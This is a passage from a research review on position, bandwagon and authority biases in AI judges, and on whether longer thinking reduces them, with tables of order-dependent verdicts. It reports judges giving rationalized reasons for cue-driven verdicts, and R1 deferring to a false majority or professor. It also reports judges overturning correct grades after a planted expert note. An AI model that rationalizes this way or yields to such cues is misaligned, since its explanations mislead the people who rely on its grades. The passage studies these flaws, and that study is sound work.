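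This produced 1,858 pairs. The most common flaw, found in a fifth of them, is changing a second factor along with the one under study, so the cause of the result is unclear. A rarer flaw is letting the method use information it should not have, for example by tuning settings on the test data.

Each judge model read the research question and both proposals, explained its reasoning, and named the more methodologically sound design. All the judges were reasoning models with thinking on, most of them at a high or maximum setting. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Per-order accuracy scores each presentation separately, while both-orders accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the sound design both times. Random guessing would give 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls the stricter measure "consistent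 accuracy" and describes testing both orders as standard practice.

Claude Opus 5 judged 77.9% of items correctly in both answer orders. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the items and scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% if refusals count as errors. Opus 4.6 scored about 66% in each order but only 43% in both.

### What the gap between the scores measures

As with the Qwen3-4B judge on RewardBench, per-order accuracy exceeds both-orders accuracy by half the share of pairs judged correctly in exactly one order. Opus 4.6's gap of 23 points therefore means that its verdict depended on the order for about 46% of pairs. A direct count gives 871 of 1,858 pairs, or 47%. On each of these pairs, the judge chose the same position in both orders, and so chose a different design each time.

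| Judge | Right in exactly one order | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 299 | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 382 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 435 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 438 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 554 | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 563 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 605 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 871 | 47% |

The 19 judges in this count average 25%. Opus 5 is not among them, but its two scores imply a share between 16% and 20%. OpenAI's o3 was not a judge, but the three GPT models are its successors.

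Each judge normally saw each order once, so some of these changes are chance. There is a way to tell how far chance could go. Suppose that order had no influence, and that a judge picked the sound design in pair $i$ with probability $p_i$ each time, independently. Then, on average,

$$\text{both-orders} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2 \;\geq\; \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^2 = (\text{per-order})^2.$$

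A judge without order effects should therefore score at least the square of its per-order accuracy, and exactly the square only if every pair is equally hard for it. Opus 4.6 scores 43%, below the square of about 44%. The pairs are also far from equally hard, since three of the strongest judges all solved 963 of them in both orders and all failed on 290. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for Opus 4.6's result. Opus 5 scores 77.9%, above the square, which is between 74% and 77%, so its gap alone does not show position bias.

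The direction of the errors is better evidence, because chance would favour neither order. Ebadian and colleagues found that when a judge was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first. If that were true of all 871 pairs that Opus 4.6 got right in only one order, it would be right on about 90% of pairs with the sound design first and 43% with it second.

Answer order also affected several judges on pairs they got right in both orders. They reported lower confidence and wrote longer thinking traces when the sound design came second. The effect was strongest in the Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini reported high confidence on every pair, so its confidence is uninformative. Lower confidence does not fully explain the longer traces, because some judges, including Opus 5, also wrote longer ones on pairs where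 their confidence stayed the same. Opus 5 may therefore still be sensitive to order, even though its score does not establish this.

Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that reading the flawed design first distorts how the judge reads the sound one. An experienced reviewer might have the same trouble, since a plausible first design can make a different choice in the second seem to need justification.

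### The reasons judges gave

A judge that prefers the first design will sometimes pick the sound one by luck. To check for this, Ebadian and colleagues took the pairs that a judge got right in only one order and gave its reasoning from that order to Opus 4.7, along with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of 8,781 cases, the reasoning correctly identified the altered element, the alteration and why it was a flaw. The figure was 92.0% for Opus 4.6 and 75.7% for Haiku 4.5. In nearly all the other cases, the judge had criticized the right element for a different reason. GPT-5.2 rechecked 160 of these classifications and reached the same result in 149.

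This is weaker evidence against luck than it looks. The two proposals are almost identical, so a judge that has to justify a preference can cite little except the altered passage. Most of the judges' explanations also gave the correct reason, which is a harder test, but a judge could still choose the first proposal and then find the flaw while looking for support. The result does show that the judges could detect the flaw, which they overlooked or excused when the order was reversed.

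Some judges assessed the same flaw in opposite ways depending on answer order. In one pair of designs, the flawed one excluded certain failures from a win rate calculation. A judge wrote that this omission "raises a red flag" when the sound design came first, but praised it for isolating the effect under study when the order was reversed.

Ebadian and colleagues describe seven recurring faults in the reasoning that led judges to choose a flawed design. In several of them, the judge relied on a feature that often accompanies good work. One judge preferred a design with a minor leak of training information because its description disclosed the leak, while the sound design did not specify the procedure. Another credited a design for following common practice in its field. Some judges repeated the flawed proposal's own justification as if it were evidence, and some relied on a false memory of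 the original paper. The appeal to common practice resembles a bandwagon cue, but here the claim of popularity may be true and comes from the judge's own knowledge.

Both-orders accuracy on 896 harder pairs rose for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when Ebadian and colleagues told the judges that one design contained a planted flaw and asked which one. It rose most when the prompt also named the type of flaw. The prompt gave away part of the answer, as the safety rubrics did for the Qwen3 judges, but the gain confirms that many of the errors were not due to missing knowledge.

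Showing the judge one design at a time removes the effect of order. On 1,000 pairs, each judge scored each design separately three times, from 0 to 100, and the design with the higher average won. Every judge's accuracy was 4 to 19 points below its per-order accuracy on pairs. Opus 4.6 lost the least, which fits the idea that order had been reducing its accuracy. Opus 5 was still the most accurate, at 68.8%. A judge with some position bias can thus be more useful than one that sees only one design at a time.

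### Why the effect may look too large

Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models had already solved in both orders. This filter keeps the benchmark hard, but it also removes pairs on which order did not matter to those models, so it probably raises the measured effect of order. The increase depends on how many pairs they removed. If they discarded as many pairs as they kept, and Opus 4.6 would have solved all the discarded ones, order would have decided 23% of the full set instead of 47%. The figures apply to close comparisons between designs, and order would change a smaller share of verdicts for a judge given mostly easy pairs.

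Some of the labels are also doubtful. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, chosen to include many that strong models had failed. From their verdicts, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%. When reviewers objected to a pair, it was usually because they considered the altered design a legitimate alternative. Such a pair has no right answer, so a judge has little besides order on which to base its choice.

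Pairs with doubtful labels could account for much of the effect in the steadiest judges. There are about 250 of them, close to the 258 on which Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict changed. But going by the reviewers' verdicts, about 70 of them are among the 963 pairs that Gemini solved in both orders, so only about 180 could explain its changes. On this estimate, at least 75 of Gemini's changes concern a real flaw. Doubtful labels can explain an even smaller share of Opus 4.6's 871 changes.

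Opus 4.6 also wrote the flaws and did much of the checking, so it may rate the flawed designs as more plausible than other judges do. That could give it more near-ties. Opus 4.5, which wrote none of the flaws, still gave inconsistent verdicts on a third of the pairs.

### An average that hides changed verdicts

Norman and colleagues ran their audit of 21 judges in March and April 2026 and found much smaller effects. They measured position bias on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, the set of chat answers that Zheng and colleagues introduced. If $P(A)$ is the share of verdicts for whichever answer stands first, with every pair shown in both orders, then

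$$\text{position bias} = |P(A) - 0.5|.$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest value, 0.002, and Opus 4.6 had 0.004. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.038, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125 and Qwen 3 8B 0.192.

Before testing the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that three with a thinking architecture would all have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.094. However, the judges did little or no thinking in these tests. To keep them comparable and stop long traces from cutting off the verdict, Norman and colleagues switched thinking off for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 tokens. The failed prediction is therefore evidence only that training a model to reason does not remove position bias when the model answers without reasoning.

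A low value can also hide many changed verdicts. Let $f$ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer in both orders and $g$ the share on which it picks the second in both. If it never declares a tie,

$$\text{position bias} = \frac{|f - g|}{2}, \qquad \text{changed verdicts} = f + g.$$

A judge with $f = g = 0.20$ has a bias of zero, yet order decides 40% of its verdicts. Kimi K2.5 had a bias of 0.004 but changed 9.5% of its verdicts when the order changed, about half in each direction. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of 0.020 and changed 18.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini had a bias of 0.013 and changed 13.7%. Some of these changes are random, and random changes also cancel in the average. MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-5.4-mini gave the least consistent verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the same prompts.

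Some of the published bias values do not fit the definition. By the formulas above, a bias of 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B requires at least 38% of verdicts to change, but the reported figure is 19%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the required minimum is 25% and the reported figure is 12%. The numbers would agree if the published bias were $|f - g|$ without the division by two, although ties could also explain part of the mismatch. The ranking of the judges is more reliable than the exact bias values, and the share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret.

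### One-letter verdicts on news summaries

The effects were much larger when the judges compared summaries. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested three models at temperature zero on 1,000 pairs from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles, showing each pair in both orders. The prompt asked for a single letter and allowed a tie. The paper does not say whether thinking was on, so its results are not evidence for or against deliberation.

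| Judge | Pairs whose verdict changed | First summary both times | Second summary both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of the 1,000 pairs and whichever came first in one pair. Zhang and colleagues estimated a bias $\beta$ for each judge, defined so that the log-odds of preferring the first of two equally good summaries are $2\beta$. Their estimates were −2.35 for Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Ignoring ties, these estimates imply that the judges would choose the first of two equally good summaries about 1%, 24% and 45% of the time, respectively.

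In the audit by Norman and colleagues, the same Haiku 4.5 changed only 12% of its verdicts on MT-Bench. The two tests used different material and different prompts, and either could explain the difference. Two summaries of the same article are often about equally good, and a judge that replies with one letter can't write out a comparison. The direction of the preference also differs from Tampered ML, where judges mostly favoured the first design. V3's preference in 2025 similarly reversed between pairs and exam options.

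### Checkable questions that are hard to check

The 2025 tests of R1 and Qwen3-4B suggested that position bias is weaker on factual tasks. Newer evidence supports this for questions that a model can readily answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option of four-way exam questions through all four positions and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. Without thinking, the gap averaged 8.9 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2.6 for V4 across four languages other than English. Thinking made V3.2's accuracy more even, while V4 already had little bias and scored slightly lower with thinking on. Li, Li and colleagues call thinking models "nearly immune" to position bias.

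That conclusion is about answering questions. Li and colleagues ran only DeepSeek models with thinking on. GPT-5.2 ran without thinking, and its gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Their measure averages over questions for each position, so it can miss changes that cancel out, as the bias figure for Kimi K2.5 did.

Judging code is a better test of the general claim, because unit tests determine which program is correct. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of programs, repairs and test cases written by strong models, whose errors are often subtle. Judges with thinking were clearly more accurate than those without. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82% and QwQ-32B 76%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no thinking phase, reached 59%. Yet the order of the two candidates changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second candidate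 on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with the correct program first when judging new code, but with the correct program second when judging repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs with labels for objective correctness, shows the same dependence on difficulty. Norman and colleagues found that 13 of 17 judges changed more verdicts there than on MT-Bench, with an average of 17% compared with 10%. This suggests that checkable answers alone don't prevent position bias. The judges' accuracy explains the pattern better. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B agreed with about two thirds of the labels and changed between 25% and 38% of their verdicts, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with about 96% and changed 2%.

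The next table shows the share of verdicts that changed with answer order for the five judges in both audits. Norman and colleagues ran the judges without thinking, except for Gemini, which had 128 thinking tokens. Ebadian and colleagues ran them with thinking.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Tampered ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 9% | 30% |
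| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 16% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 2% | 47% |

The columns do not isolate the effect of thinking, because both the tasks and the settings differ. Long deliberation does not guarantee a stable verdict, since Opus 4.6 still changed verdicts on Tampered ML at its maximum thinking setting. Which judge was steadier also depended on the benchmark. Opus 4.6 changed a third as many verdicts as GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench but three times as many on Tampered ML.

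Tampered ML is arguably not a factual task, because whether a flaw matters is partly a matter of judgment. Before the reviewers learned which design was altered, they preferred the original in only 59% of pairs. CodeJudgeBench avoids this objection because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

The claim that position bias is weaker on factual tasks therefore holds when the judge can settle the question with confidence. A judge that misses an error, or is unsure how much it matters, can still be swayed by answer order, even if someone else could verify the right answer. Developers tend to use the strongest judges in such cases, to compare the work of other strong models, and low bias on ordinary chat answers is weak evidence of low bias on these comparisons. They would learn more by showing the judge a sample of the actual pairs in both orders and counting the verdicts that change.

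## Whether longer thinking lowers bias

A test that switches thinking on and off, like the one on the Qwen3 judges, compares only two amounts of thinking. If thinking itself reduces bias, longer thinking should reduce it further. Li and colleagues made a similar assumption when they concluded that spending more tokens on explicit reasoning is a general remedy for position bias. Their evidence was that DeepSeek's models used information from several documents more evenly with reasoning than without it. Three studies from 2026 examine the length of thinking directly. Bias grows with length in one, stays level in another, and mostly shrinks in the third.

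None of the three studies varies how long a judge thinks when grading answers. They test models on exam questions, business decisions and numerical estimates. A judge also has to choose while something irrelevant in the prompt influences its choice. But the size of the effects does not carry over to judges, because a judge reads other models' answers and often has to choose between two that are nearly equal. The direction may differ too, as it did when V3 favoured the second of two answers but the first of ten exam options.

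### More position bias in longer traces

*More Thinking, More Bias*, a paper from May 2026, tests position bias on multiple-choice questions. A position bias score usually measures how far a model's choices depart from an even spread over the option slots. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) gives a common version. If a model puts a share $p_i$ of its answers in slot $i$ of $K$ slots, then

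$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|p_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|.$$

The score is 0 for a model that picks every slot equally often and 1.5 for a model that always picks the same one of four. Versions of the score differ in scale, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

In 12 of 13 configurations, position bias was higher on longer traces after correcting for accuracy. The full-size R1 (671 billion parameters) scored 0.019 for position bias overall, but 0.071 on the quarter of its answers with the longest traces. An average over all questions can therefore be close to zero even when a model shows more position bias on its hardest questions.

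Accuracy alone limits how high such a score can go. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the slots, only wrong answers can make the model's choices uneven, so a model that is right on a share $a$ of the questions cannot score above $2(1-a)$ on the common version. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), R1 got 97.7% of 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test right, and 97.4% with the options shuffled. At that accuracy its score could not exceed about 0.05, however strongly it favoured one slot when unsure. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) describes the same problem and recommends testing every possible order of the options instead of a single shuffle.

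The LSAT paper's results for small models do not rule out position bias, though the paper takes them as evidence against it. After the shuffle, two distillations of R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 25% to 30% of the questions, about equally often in each direction. The paper concludes that the changes were random. But a random shuffle is as likely to move the correct answer into a favoured slot as out of it, so a model that always chose the first option when unsure would also switch about equally often in each direction. Counting how often the models chose each slot would test for position bias.

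R1's longest traces probably belong to its hardest questions, where it makes more errors and a preference for a slot can affect more of its answers. Difficulty alone could explain the higher score in that quarter of the questions. Chance could also explain part of it, because any random departure from an even spread raises the common version of the score, and such departures roughly double in size when the number of questions falls to a quarter.

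The correction for accuracy is meant to remove the effect of difficulty. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two quantities after subtracting what a third one predicts about each. If $r_{LB}$ is the correlation between trace length and bias, and $r_{LA}$ and $r_{BA}$ are their correlations with accuracy, then

$$r_{LB\cdot A} = \frac{r_{LB} - r_{LA}\,r_{BA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{LA}^2)(1-r_{BA}^2)}}.$$

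The partial correlations between length and bias in *More Thinking, More Bias*, controlling for accuracy, ranged from 0.11 to 0.41. Values of this size can arise even if length has no effect on bias, because accuracy is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A model can guess a hard question correctly or slip on an easy one. Suppose difficulty is the only link between length and bias, and it correlates at 0.6 with each of them and at −0.7 with accuracy. Length and bias then correlate at $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, and each correlates at −0.42 with accuracy. The partial correlation is $(0.36 - 0.176)/(1 - 0.176) \approx 0.22$, near the middle of the reported range.

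### What cutting a trace short can show

A truncation experiment avoids this problem by holding the question, and therefore its difficulty, fixed. The tester cuts a finished trace at different points and makes the model answer from what remains. Comparing the answers from early and late cuts shows the effect of the extra text. In *More Thinking, More Bias*, position-driven answers rose from 16% to 32% over the course of the traces in R1-Qwen-7B, a small model distilled from R1.

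The comparison is sound only if the same questions appear at every cut. If short traces drop out of the later groups because they have already ended, the hard questions remain and difficulty again confounds the comparison.

Even on the same questions, a truncated trace differs from a short one. A model asked to think briefly can organise its reasoning to fit, while a truncated trace stops in the middle of a calculation. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the later part of a long trace, not how the model would have answered if asked to think less, which is what a developer setting a budget needs to know.

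Cutting a model's thinking short may also hide a preference it already has. If the model has not settled on an answer, its forced choice is partly random, so a weak leaning towards one slot is hard to see. The leaning becomes a firm choice as the model commits. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) found a similar effect when it compared a model's answers to two versions of the same case that should get the same decision. Thinking made the model more confident in whichever answer it was already moving towards for each version. When it was moving towards different answers, the gap between them grew until it gave two confident, contradictory decisions. When it was moving towards the same answer, thinking removed the difference. The researchers sorted the cases by how the thinking ended, so a large final gap in the first group is partly a result of the method. This still explains how longer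 thinking could remove the bias from some answers and entrench it in others.

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cut traces from Qwen3 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models at fixed percentages, then fed the parts back to the same model or a different one. The models became more accurate and more committed to an answer as they received more of a trace, mainly because of its content rather than its length. Extra text should therefore reduce position bias on questions the model can solve, and the rise in R1-Qwen-7B's position bias probably came from questions it could not solve.

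Truncating a trace gives fair evidence that its later text can make a small distilled model's answers depend more on position. It is weaker evidence about large models such as R1, for which difficulty could also explain the result of the quartile comparison.

### Requested and realized thinking

The second study, *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, by Obada Kraishan, tries to control the amount of thinking directly. Kraishan took 30 short management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases known from human psychology. In anchoring, for instance, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, and in escalation of commitment, people stay with a failing plan because they chose it. Each scenario has a control version and a manipulated version, and the model answers both on a 7- or 11-option scale.

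Let $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ be the average option that the model chooses in the control and manipulated versions, $n$ the number of options, and $k$ either $+1$ or $-1$, depending on which way the manipulation moves people. The bias score is

$$s = k\cdot\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}.$$

A positive score means the model moved in the same direction as people do, and the size $|s|$ measures how far it moved in either direction. Kraishan asked seven models from four families each question ten times at temperature 1.0, with ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens for the reasoning models, for a total of 12,350 calls.

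The ceiling on thinking tokens is only a request, and the models responded to it differently. The table gives the average number they used.

| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

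GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every positive ceiling, because the service that relayed the requests converted the ceiling into a coarse effort level. Thinking could not be turned off for R1 and Qwen3, and 79% of R1's calls exceeded the 1,024 ceiling. A plot of bias against the requested ceiling would be flat for these models even if longer thinking affected bias, because the amount of thinking barely changed.

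Kraishan therefore measured the amount of thinking by the tokens each model actually spent. Bias did not reliably fall with more tokens in any model. For Claude, however, the slope mostly reflects another comparison of thinking on and off, and Kraishan acknowledges the same for GPT-5.1. The test used the logarithm of the token count plus one. On that scale, Claude's range from 0 to 620 tokens covers 9.3 doublings, of which 8.8 lie between no thinking and 437 tokens. Only half a doubling separates the lowest and highest positive ceilings.

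The comparison between model types draws on more data. Reasoning models had a slightly higher average bias than their non-reasoning counterparts in every model family, for example 0.275 for R1 and 0.249 for V3. The pooled difference was +0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074, $p = .157$), so it could easily be due to chance. Bias scores were around 0.25 to 0.30, so even the lower end of the interval corresponds to a reduction of only about 4%. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a strong protective effect of thinking.

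Two features of the score weaken this conclusion. First, $|s|$ can never be negative, so chance inflates it. If a model's choices on a 7-point scale vary by about one step between runs, ten runs of each version would give an average $|s|$ of about 0.06 even with no bias. As with the robustness rates for judges, repeating the control version would have shown how much of the score was noise.

Also, some of what the score counts as bias may be sound reasoning. Only anchoring moved the models in the same direction as humans. Framing and loss aversion moved them the opposite way, and loss aversion had the average score furthest from zero by far, at −0.59. Kraishan notes that a decision-maker who maximized expected value would produce this reversal. Thinking longer would give such a model no reason to change its choice. Loss aversion makes up about 44% of the sum of the six biases' average scores,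 ignoring sign, so it has a large influence on the overall result.

Anchoring is the cleaner test, and it was as strong at the highest token counts as at the lowest. This part of the study is the most relevant to judges because a number in the prompt, such as an earlier grade, can pull a score in the same way.

### When a convenient first estimate ends the search

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found the opposite relationship. They asked models for quantities that nobody can look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt adds that the user and a friend have made a bet: an estimate above a stated threshold sends money to a good cause, and a lower one sends it to a bad cause. A second version of the prompt swaps the two causes. The threshold is the model's own median estimate without the note, so an unaffected model should land on the good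 side half the time. Bias is defined as

$$\text{bias} = 2\,(p_{\text{good}} - 0.5),$$

where $p_{\text{good}}$ is the share of estimates that lead to the good donation, averaged over the two versions. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 0.8, meaning that some 90% of their estimates fell on the good side. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16.

The researchers then sorted each model's traces by length into five equal groups. In most models, the groups with longer traces were less biased. The exceptions were the Qwen models and Gemini 2.5.

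Betley and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that thinking helps. Models usually write down a first estimate early in the trace and then revise it. Most models continue for longer and try more estimates when the first one falls on the bad side, and they tend to stop sooner when it falls on the good side. A first estimate on the bad side therefore causes a longer trace, and it also makes a final answer on the bad side more likely, because later estimates stay close to the first. With Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting, the final answer landed on the good side in 92% of cases when the first estimate did, and in 48% when it did not.

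This effect can be strong. Suppose, for example, that 50 traces start on each side and every trace that starts on the bad side is longer.

| First estimate | Trace | Final answers on the good side | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good side | Short | 46 of 50 | 0.84 |
| Bad side | Long | 24 of 50 | −0.04 |

The donation note had most of its effect in the long traces, although they look unbiased. In 24 of them, the model's estimate moved from the bad side of the threshold to the good side, while only 4 of the short traces moved the other way. A model that was only refining its estimates would cross the threshold about equally often in both directions. Betley and colleagues also found that the last estimate in the trace was more biased than the first in every model, even though longer traces ended up less biased than short ones.

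The model determines the length of its own trace, so neither pattern shows what would happen if a user made it think more. To test that, the experimenter has to vary the amount of thinking. Betley and colleagues did this with the effort setting, and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were all less biased at maximum effort than at high effort. An unwelcome first estimate cannot explain this difference, because the experimenter chose the setting before the model made any estimate.

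A second task gave a similar result. Betley and colleagues asked models to pick one of two leisure activities at random, and checked whether they picked the ones they had rated highly elsewhere. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 strongly favoured highly rated activities at lower effort but not at maximum effort. Part of this difference again comes from whether the model thought at all, since Opus 4.7 without tools wrote a reasoning trace in only 1.7% of cases at the second-highest setting. High effort did not always remove the bias in other models. With GPT-5.5 at its extra-high setting and no tools, the correlation between ratings and choices was 0.82.

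Changing the effort setting is a true intervention, but besides changing the number of tokens, a higher setting may make a model start from a different estimate or check its work differently. The result supports raising the effort setting on these Claude models, but it is weaker evidence about why that works.

The effort result differs from Kraishan's null result for anchoring, perhaps because the two tests used different types of influence. Most of the models in the donation test described the note as an attempt to manipulate them, so they could guard against it, whereas an anchor looks like an ordinary part of the problem. If so, extra thought should help judges more with a planted majority claim than with answer order, since nothing in the prompt makes the order look suspicious. The Qwen3-4B judge does not fit this explanation, because thinking reduced its order effect and did little against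 the false majority in particular.

One experiment by Betley and colleagues did involve grading. Coding agents read a file of questions and picked the best of four answers to each. One model had written all the answers, but the file randomly attributed them to four different models. On mathematical proofs, the agent running Opus 4.7 chose the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%, while a judge that ignored labels would choose each in 25%. The experiment shows that the bias affects judges, but it did not vary the length of thinking, so it does not show whether longer thinking would remove the bias.

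### Why hard questions bring long traces and biased answers

Difficulty affects both trace length and bias. A model that can't settle a question keeps reasoning, and when it runs out of reasons it is more open to irrelevant influences. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters*, an earlier study of GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT, found that models were more sensitive to the order of options on tasks where they made more errors. It proposed that this happens when a model is both uncertain between its top choices and inclined to prefer certain positions. That uncertainty also produces long traces, so a position preference would appear in them even if the extra text had no effect.

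Bias alone can also lengthen a trace. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) attributes much of the overthinking in reasoning models to a first guess that the model forms from the question before it reasons. When its reasoning leads to a different answer, the model goes back to reflect, sometimes after it has already found the right answer. Experiments that planted such guesses or removed the question partway through the trace supported this causal link. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), R1, o3-mini and two other reasoning models spent more tokens on tasks that went against common associations than on tasks that matched them. In such cases, a long trace is a sign that the model is working against a bias, and its answer may well be right.

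These two routes predict different things about the final answer, so length alone cannot show whether a verdict is biased. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that longer traces from Qwen3 models had much higher odds of a biased output. So did traces labelled as overthinking, even after controlling for length. The type of reasoning therefore matters as well as its length, but the study did not establish whether the overthinking produced the bias or the bias produced the overthinking.

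Longer thinking can also do harm when a question needs little reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b on factual questions. At low effort, the model expressed doubt about a date. At higher effort, it began with a tentative guess, returned to it repeatedly, added invented details and ended up "fairly sure". The researchers call this confirmation bias. They also report that, on one question set, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The percentage would fall by the same amount if the wrong answer appeared at the same word in a trace 2.7 times as long, so the repetitions and invented details are better evidence.

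A judge that cannot check an answer may likewise form an early preference for whichever answer comes first, then spend the rest of the trace finding support for it. Ebadian and colleagues saw longer traces when the sound design came second. The extra length may come from overcoming the first design's appeal, in which case cutting a trace short would make the verdicts worse.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by having a judge compare the same pairs at several randomly assigned effort levels, with each pair shown in both orders. It would also need to repeat identical prompts to measure how often verdicts change by chance, and record how many tokens the judge used. If more effort made fewer verdicts depend on order for checkable pairs but not for near-ties, the benefit would come from solving the question. If more effort made more verdicts depend on order for near-ties, the extra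 reasoning would be strengthening a preference the judge had from the start.

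## What the thinking traces show: checking or rationalizing

A thinking trace can show how a cue changed a verdict only if it reflects the process that produced the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects that process. Faithfulness is separate from accuracy, since a judge can reach the right verdict and give reasons that played no part in the decision.

Rationalization, or giving other reasons for a verdict that a cue brought about, is one kind of unfaithfulness. Nobody can observe the causes of a verdict directly, so Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, propose a testable substitute called cue invariance. Let $X$ be the texts under judgment, $C$ the cue, $r$ the verdict, $e$ the explanation and $\phi(e)$ any measurable property of the explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if

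$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X].$$

A judge can satisfy the first condition and fail the second by reaching the same verdict for different reasons. A judge that writes "I will ignore the label" also fails the second, because the label has affected its explanation. Testing for cue invariance can therefore show that a cue affected the explanation, but not whether the explanation was honest about the cue's influence.

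### Two traces from DeepSeek-R1

Wang and colleagues published example traces with their 2025 audit, which found that R1 became less accurate when prompts included false majority claims or cited experts. In the bandwagon example, the question is what Corelli has a passion for. Answer A gives music and romance, and adds that this is evident from the context. Answer B gives the same fact in one short sentence. The prompt claims that 90% of people believe A is better, although B is counted as correct.

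R1 first notes that both answers contain the same facts and that it should compare their completeness. It then turns to the 90% figure, takes it as a sign that it is "missing something", and suggests that A's additional context may make A better. On a second look, it credits A with providing context and claiming evidence, and faults B for stating facts without support. It concludes, in line with the majority, that A is more comprehensive and better substantiated.

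On its second look, R1 finds no new fact about either answer. It changes its standard from completeness to evidential support, and the majority's answer happens to do better on the new standard. Even that advantage is slight, because A only asserts that evidence exists. The trace mentions the majority, so a reader can see where the search for new reasons began. But the reasons R1 finally gives concern the quality of the answers, although it had found nothing to separate them before it noticed the figure.

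In the authority example, the question is about the long-term effects of Tsar Alexander II's emancipation of the serfs and has ten options. The prompt attributes one of them, a decline in agriculture as serfs abandoned farming, to a Professor Johnson of Harvard. R1 first weighs this option against the historical evidence and doubts it, because serfs remained tied to the land until they had bought it and most stayed in the countryside. It finds reasonable points in favour of four other options. Then it considers the professor's standing, hesitates to contradict him, and chooses his option without being confident in it.

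R1's criteria do not change here. At the end of the trace, the evidence still counts against the chosen option, and the trace lists the professor's statement as the reason for the choice. A developer who read it would know that the verdict was based on that statement and could discard the verdict. The conclusion of the Corelli trace, read alone, looks like an ordinary comparison of two answers.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found open deference on a larger scale in a controlled experiment. It tested four judge models that could run code, query databases and inspect files before grading another AI system's work. Each judge graded an item three times, then three more times after the researchers added a note saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion. The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, a judge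 confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then followed the note and failed the work.

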